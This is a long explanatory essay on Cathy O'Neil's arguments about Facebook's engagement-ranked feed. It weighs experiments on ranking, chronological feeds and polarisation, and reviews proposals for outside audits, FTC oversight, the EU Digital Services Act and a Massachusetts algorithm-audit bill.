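Some kinds of engagement are worse proxies than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and measured which values appeared in the posts that X promoted. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the ranking tended to promote posts that went against them (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

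Replies may explain this. The posts people liked and reposted generally fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats went slightly against their values. People often reply to argue, and Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If this explanation is right, O'Neil's original remedy of improving the proxies could start with giving replies less weight. The explanation is tentative because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and did not test it directly.

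These findings apply only partly to Facebook. Twitter and Facebook both rank posts by predicted engagement, and *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing side drew more engagement on both, although its evidence is correlational. But about half the posts in feeds collected from X (formerly Twitter) in one later experiment were political, compared with about 7 percent on Facebook, so the same flaw would affect far fewer of the posts a Facebook user sees. Ranking might also compare better with a chronological feed on Facebook, because Twitter users choose whom to follow, while Facebook users accumulate friends whose posts they may not want.

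### The chronological feed

That difference was central to O'Neil's later argument. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents, told a Senate panel that ordering posts by time would make the site safer, as The Next Web's *Facebook whistleblower has an obvious solution to fix the news feed* (2021) reported. O'Neil disagreed in a late 2021 Bloomberg Opinion column, *A Chronological Feed Wouldn't Fix Facebook*. She accepted that the algorithm stirred up hatred and conspiracy theories, but argued that for years it had also hidden posts from people whom users had befriended but didn't want to hear from. Without that filtering, users would see a stream of dull baby pictures, and she expected them to prefer outrageous posts from dubious sources.

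O'Neil argued that people would have chosen their friends more carefully if Facebook had always shown posts in chronological order. Because they had not, she said, the site now needed an algorithm to be usable. She had wanted Facebook to improve its proxies in 2016, but now she offered no alternative and called the company "a destructive force that causes real harm and has no easy fix".

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had already run the relevant experiment, which they published in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. For three months around the 2020 election, they moved some users to a chronological feed and left others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

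People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, which is consistent with O'Neil's column. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. This is direct evidence that the usual ranking made feeds more hostile and less mixed. But the chronological feed also contained more content that was political or from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking seems to have reduced users' exposure to some misinformation. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarised they were on issues, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation), or how much they knew about politics.

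The result on knowledge matters most for O'Neil's argument that the feed was eroding the informed public a democracy needs. Another Meta experiment fits her argument even less well. Guess and his colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less news from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news. More of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all of it took away more good information than bad.

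In *Science* in 2024, Bagchi and colleagues criticised the chronological-feed study, pointing out that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the November vote to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation that the comparison group saw, so the study may have made Facebook's ranking look better at keeping out untrustworthy content than it normally was. The objection also limits the result on attitudes, since a chronological feed might have compared more favourably with Facebook's normal ranking, though Bagchi and colleagues did not show that it would have.

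### Fewer like-minded posts

Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they lowered the ranking of content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for about half of 23,377 Facebook users. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 percent of the feed to 36.2 percent. Content from sources with opposing politics rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and most of the remaining space went to sources with no clear leaning.

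This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. People also partly resisted the change, becoming more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to engage with posts from the other side.

These results are evidence against the idea that bubbles on Facebook keep people divided from one month to the next. They are weaker evidence about the effects of hostile content, because uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of the feed. If anger at the other side divides people more than agreement with their own side does, the experiment mainly changed the less important factor.

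### Experiments on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied how much hostile political content people saw. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they read. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* compared the effect to about three years of change in American attitudes.

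The experiment shows that ranking can divide people, but not that X's own ranking does, because the researchers wrote the rules. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. But Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking increased hostility in the feed, the kind of content that made the difference here. Moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. A platform might therefore be able to make its feed less hostile without losing likes and shares, despite the conflict O'Neil describes between profit and quality.

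Another experiment used X's real ranking and helps to explain why switching an algorithm off may do so little. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Because 24 percent of the users had already chosen the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

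Switching on X's ranking moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Trump as unacceptable. Switching ranking off had almost no effect on views. Neither change affected party loyalty or dislike of the other party, so X's ranking seems to have changed people's views without making them more polarised.

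The researchers think the effect lasted because people started following accounts that the ranking showed them, particularly conservative activists. The chronological feeds of users who had switched ranking on contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had stayed with chronological order. People who later switch ranking off still follow those accounts. O'Neil's 2021 column argues similarly that a chronological Facebook feed still depends on a network formed under the algorithm.

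Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, such as wanting more control over what they see, and may react differently to ranking. The conservative shift is also specific to X in 2023, and it appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. This may matter more for O'Neil's argument because the ranking system showed users less journalism, although on a different platform and several years after she described the danger.

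A third experiment took place on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets users install their own feeds. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* describes how 2,000 people were randomly assigned one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted the accounts that engagement ranking tends to promote too much. Northwestern University (2026), whose researcher William Brady led the study, reports that engagement ranking increased moral outrage and made people worse at judging what was normal in their network. Fact-checkers would miss this kind of misinformation, because people could get a false idea of what others think even if every post were accurate.

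### What a three-month experiment can't measure

Each of these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's the same. This design can identify cause and effect, but it misses any harm that reaches both groups. Suppose a newspaper has replaced its city hall reporter with someone who writes listicles, because listicles do better on Facebook. Users with chronological feeds and users with ranked feeds both see the listicles, and neither group learns what happened at city hall. The experiment would find no difference in their knowledge, even if ranking had made both groups less informed.

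The same applies to what ordinary users write. Milli and colleagues point out that people may learn to produce the kind of posts that ranking rewards, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. O'Neil's claim that publishers chase clicks is about effects like these. To test it, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, probably for years, and study the local press as well as its readers.

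The participants in the 2020 experiments had already been using Facebook. If the feed had shaped their opinions, three months of a different feed might not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they found no sign that their experiment affected long-standing users differently from people who had joined more recently. This is mild evidence against a slow build-up of the feed's effects, but the more recent users had also used Facebook before the experiment, and they lived in the same media environment as everyone else.

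Timing and measurement may also have hidden some effects. Few people change their minds about the parties in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that measuring broad, stable attitudes is a poor way to detect a feed's effects, and that researchers should also ask people about their experiences with particular content. The experiments were also less sensitive to changes in votes than their size suggests. Nyhan and colleagues designed theirs to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice, about twice the margin in the states that decided the 2016 election.

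Experiments that take people off Facebook avoid one of these problems, because they also remove the friends and pages that people acquired under the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. But leaving also removes everything else on the site, so the result can't be attributed to the ranking. People who leave also still read newspapers that depend on Facebook and live among neighbours who use it.

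## O'Neil's calls for outside audits, and what became of them

The researchers who have seen the most of Facebook's ranking either worked for the company or, as in the 2020 experiments, worked with it on terms it had accepted. Since 2016 O'Neil has wanted outsiders to be able to examine the platform. She first offered to audit Facebook herself, but five years later she thought nobody could audit all of it and wanted a regulator to look for particular harms instead.

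### The offer of 2016

An algorithmic audit tests an algorithm's effects on people, using its outputs, its data or its code. In the conclusion of her book, O'Neil recommends starting with the outputs. The auditor treats the model as a black box and infers its assumptions from what goes in and what comes out. New York's model for rating schoolteachers gave one teacher, Tim Clifford, a 6 one year and a 96 the next. O'Neil found that other teachers' scores were scattered almost at random from year to year, which showed, without the source code, that the model measured almost nothing.

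Auditing a website this way usually requires fake users. O'Neil describes Princeton researchers who built software robots that posed online as rich people, poor people, or people with mental health problems, so that the researchers could study how automated systems treated them. Facebook's real-name rule makes such audits harder. O'Neil admires the rule because it makes users accountable for what they post, but she thinks Facebook should be accountable too, "which means opening its platform to more data auditors".

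She also liked crowdsourcing, in which real users share what they have seen. After the 2012 election, the news organisation ProPublica used it to reconstruct how Obama's campaign had targeted its messages, and found that different groups had heard praise of the president from different celebrities. The result was harmless, but O'Neil valued it because it left less room for rumour.

In November 2016, O'Neil offered on mathbabe to audit the feed and wrote that she would love Facebook to be ORCAA's first client. Paul Schäfer commented that a company with no interest in public goods would not want to hire her, but that perhaps somebody should force it to hire her or an equally good competitor.

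In a December 2016 interview with the Los Angeles Times, O'Neil said that she had "zero clients" for her audits. She thought companies preferred not to know what their algorithms were doing, and that only legal risk, reputational risk or overwhelming public pressure would change that. She also said that, if hired, she would want to sign a non-disclosure agreement and would not write up what she found.

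That promise is hard to reconcile with her book, where she criticises Google for preferring to keep any audits for bias internal. She writes that insiders tend to find what they expect, and that a company would want to keep findings that threaten its profits from the public. An outside auditor might be less prone to finding what it expects, but a confidential contract would still let the company hide the results. If ORCAA had found that the feed left voters misinformed, the voters would not have been told.

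In August 2017, O'Neil told DW that people should press Facebook to create a place where any journalist or citizen could look up every political ad on the platform. She then extended the proposal to all ads, since some political ads don't look political.

In the afterword to her paperback, published a few weeks later, O'Neil gave audits a different purpose. She suggests that people stop fighting over which single metric makes an algorithm fair and "instead try to identify the stakeholders and weigh their relative harms", in a passage that appears in Whiki's *O'Neil 2016*, a set of reader's notes.

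### "A job I would never take on"

In her BusinessLIVE column *What should be done about Facebook's algorithms?*, published the week of Frances Haugen's Senate testimony in October 2021, O'Neil explains why her usual auditing method would fail. To audit an algorithm that grades exams, for example, she lists the groups it affects, such as students, teachers and schools, and divides them by race, gender and income, which usually gives 10 or 12 categories. She then tests whether the algorithm treats any of them unfairly and suggests fixes.

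O'Neil argued that the list would never end for Facebook, and that any audit would miss something important. Her example is Myanmar, where people used Facebook to spread misinformation about the country's Muslim minority before and during a genocide. She could not imagine an auditor in 2016 anticipating that. She wrote that she had long called fixing Facebook's algorithm "a job I would never take on".

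O'Neil's view had changed since November 2016, when she offered to measure the algorithm. She had also proposed fixing it with better proxies. By 2021 she doubted that an auditor could even measure the whole thing. The afterword helps to explain the change. In 2016 she wanted to measure one effect, the filter bubble's influence on voters, which is a hard but finite task. An audit that weighs the harms to everybody an algorithm affects is out of reach for a platform with billions of users.

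The Myanmar example supports O'Neil's point about the number of groups better than her point about foresight. Human rights workers had warned Facebook about anti-Muslim hatred there well before 2016, and in 2014 a false rape accusation that spread on the site helped set off deadly riots in Mandalay. People who knew the country saw the danger, though a statistician in New York might well have missed it.

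### Testing for one harm at a time

O'Neil proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, draw up a list of outcomes it wants to prevent. Her examples were self-harm among teenage girls, radicalisation of the kind that led to the Capitol riot, and the undermining of trust in elections. The FTC would order Facebook to supply the data needed to test whether its algorithms contribute to each outcome. The data would include several measures of each outcome and be updated daily or weekly. Facebook could run its business as it liked, but the FTC would have the evidence to hold it liable for the results.

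O'Neil testified to the Senate three weeks after Haugen. In her written *Testimony for "Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism"* (2021), she explained why she would not rely on Facebook to delete harmful posts. Its filters search for posts that resemble material moderators have already banned, so new wording gets through. According to Facebook's own research, the filters caught 2 to 5 percent of prohibited content. She also went further than she had in the column, asking that companies either supply evidence that their products do not cause the listed harms or hand over raw data so that others could check.

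A study can at most estimate an upper limit on the harm, not prove that there is none, so a regulator would also have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

The plan would involve a lot of work. To study trust in elections, for example, the FTC would need to measure that trust, perhaps with a weekly survey asking a random sample of users whether they expect officials to count the votes accurately. It would also need to know which posts alleging fraud each person saw and how high the feed ranked them. Even then, a link between seeing these posts and distrusting elections would prove little, because people who already distrust elections seek out such posts and have friends who share them.

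A better test would randomly assign users to two groups. One would keep the usual ranking, and the other would get a ranking that ignored predicted comments and shares when placing posts about elections. If 60 percent of people trusted the count to begin with, the FTC would need about 9,500 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a two-point fall, and about 38,000 to detect a one-point fall. Those are small numbers for Facebook, but no outsider could run the test, and O'Neil's plan covers only data. The FTC would have to obtain the results of experiments the company had already run, or order new ones, which would require much more power than demanding records.

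Trust is also a poor thing to maximise, because accurate reports of broken voting machines lower it, as do invented ones. The FTC would do better to measure belief in specific false claims, which would require someone to maintain a list of them.

The plan also has the weakness that O'Neil found in a full audit. A regulator can list only the harms it has thought of, and an American consumer agency making a list in 2016 would have been unlikely to include harms in Myanmar.

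### Liability, speech and privacy

O'Neil said her plan needed no change to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If somebody libels you on Facebook, you can sue that person but generally not Facebook. She reasoned that the company would be held responsible for the effects of its algorithm, not for the posts.

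American courts disagree about whether that distinction works. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook even when its algorithms had recommended material from Hamas. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a suit over a dangerous "challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to a ten-year-old girl. The FTC would also need a law that Facebook had broken. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but losing faith in elections is not obviously the kind of injury those rules cover. So even if O'Neil is right that Section 230 could stay as it is, Congress might still have to pass a new law.

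Free speech is a harder problem. The FTC would not order Facebook to remove anything, but liability is meant to change the company's behavior, and the easiest way to avoid blame for falling trust would be to bury criticism of how an election was run, accurate or not. The list would also depend on who was in office. In February 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into whether technology platforms were censoring their users, which is nearly the opposite complaint.

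The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's choices about what to include in a feed. It did not decide whether this protection extends to algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. Ranking by engagement, the practice O'Neil objects to, might therefore have less protection than ranking by editorial judgement, though Facebook's feed mixes the two.

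Opening the data has its own risks, even if only researchers get access. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook profiles through an academic. O'Neil's proposal would give a government agency weekly records of what citizens read about elections and whether they trust them, which is highly sensitive data. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who testified alongside her, suggested a safer route, according to the U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 117-514*. The FTC might vet researchers, who would then analyse privacy-protected data through a secure channel.

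Persily also passed on the companies' best argument against blaming ranking algorithms, which is that harmful content is at least as common on encrypted services without them, such as WhatsApp. This is a fair warning against assuming that the algorithm is responsible, but ranking can still make hateful messages spread further than they otherwise would. Persily himself thought that a sizeable minority of users see and produce an enormous amount of the worst material, and that outsiders can't easily find those people with surveys. Only the company's data would show what was happening to them.

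### What Facebook opened and closed

Advertising is the area where Facebook came closest to giving O'Neil what she wanted. In May 2018, nine months after the DW interview, it opened a public archive of political ads in the United States, and in 2019 it expanded the archive into an Ad Library covering all active ads. Anyone can look up a political ad there and see who paid for it, roughly how much they spent, and the age, sex and location of the people who saw it. Pressure from Congress over Russian ad purchases probably mattered more than anything O'Neil had said.

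The American library keeps old ads only if they count as political, so it can lose the ones that worried O'Neil, which are political but don't look it. For its first few years, it also left out the audience each advertiser had chosen. Researchers at New York University tried to fill that gap with the Ad Observatory, a project much like the ProPublica one O'Neil had praised. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them.

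In August 2021 Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts. It said they were collecting data without permission and cited its privacy obligations under a settlement with the FTC. An FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Two months later, Persily told the Senate that the NYU group had been "kicked off the platform" and asked for legal immunity for researchers who collect data in this way.

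For ordinary posts, the main tool available to journalists and outside researchers was CrowdTangle, which Facebook had bought in 2016. It showed which public posts were drawing the most engagement. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election, and offered the Meta Content Library instead. The new tool shows how many views a post received, which CrowdTangle did not. But only researchers at academic and non-profit institutions can apply, so most newsrooms lost access.

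Researchers could not have answered O'Neil's question about the feed with either tool. The tools show what was popular, but to find out what the ranking did, a researcher also needs to know which posts it left out.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone much further. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies special rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess whether their services, including their ranking systems, create "systemic" risks, which include harm to elections and civic discourse, and they must act to reduce those risks. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study the risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025.

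The DSA's paid outside auditor is close to O'Neil's 2016 offer, except that the platform must publish the report, with confidential parts removed. The law also names harms and requires platforms to provide data, which is close to her 2021 plan. But the company makes the first assessment of its own risks, and O'Neil had warned in her book about insiders who don't ask the most probing questions.

The European Commission has since made a similar complaint. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accused Meta of failing to analyse the risk of scam advertisements properly, and said the problem had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments. If that is right, the yearly audits did not stop it either.

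Meta can still answer that charge, and most of the Commission's other cases against it are unfinished. On 30 November 2026 Meta avoided a fine by agreeing to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The October 2025 charges over researcher access remain unresolved. In July 2026 the Commission also objected to addictive design on Facebook and Instagram, and MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms among the features at issue. The rest of the investigation is still open, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

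| Issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting illegal content and appealing removals | Binding commitments, no fine |
| Researchers' access to data | Preliminary finding, October 2025 |
| Addictive design, including recommendations | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |
| Disinformation, visibility of political content, lack of a real-time tool for monitoring elections | Under investigation since April 2024 |

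The items in the last row are closest to O'Neil's complaint about 2016 and have progressed least. A Commission spokesperson said that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the areas still open. Meta has a reason to settle eventually, because breaking the DSA can cost a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but redesigning a ranking system is harder than redesigning a button.

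### Massachusetts and Congress

No US federal law gives researchers comparable access. At a Senate hearing on the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute was still asking for legal protection for people who study social media, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

O'Neil has turned to the states, and in September 2025 she testified for a Massachusetts bill, S.51. According to Citizen Portal's *Researchers, parents and doctors urge algorithm audits to protect adolescents* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, she said auditors could use detailed records of individual transactions to work out which groups a platform exposes to manipulative content. She had seen the technique used in a case against a payday lender. This is the black-box method from her book, but it uses the company's records instead of fake users.

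The bill itself, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to social media, algorithm accountability, and transparency* (2025), is close to her 2021 plan, with the state's attorney general in place of the FTC. It also deals with the trouble over her 2016 offer. Platforms would pay for the audits, which would normally be monthly, but the attorney general's office would choose the auditors. The reports would be public except for trade secrets and privileged material. Platforms could be fined up to $500,000 for failing to register or for late or misleading reports, but not merely because an audit found harm. They would have targets for reducing the harm only if they agreed to them.

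The technology trade group CCIA (2025) objected that companies would be more candid if the reports stayed confidential. O'Neil had presumably been willing to sign a non-disclosure agreement for the same reason. Candour matters less when the auditor works from the company's raw records, though someone there still has to explain them. CCIA also complained that "addiction" has no clear scientific meaning in this setting. That is a reasonable objection to one item on the bill's list of harms, but a weak one to others, such as sexual exploitation or the marketing of drugs.

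A committee backed the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means, the last step that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a different bill, aimed at features that keep minors on a platform, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Cracks Down on Social Media Companies* (2026). Even if S.51 became law, it would not test what O'Neil set out to measure in 2016, because it lists only harms to children, none of which concerns elections or what voters know.
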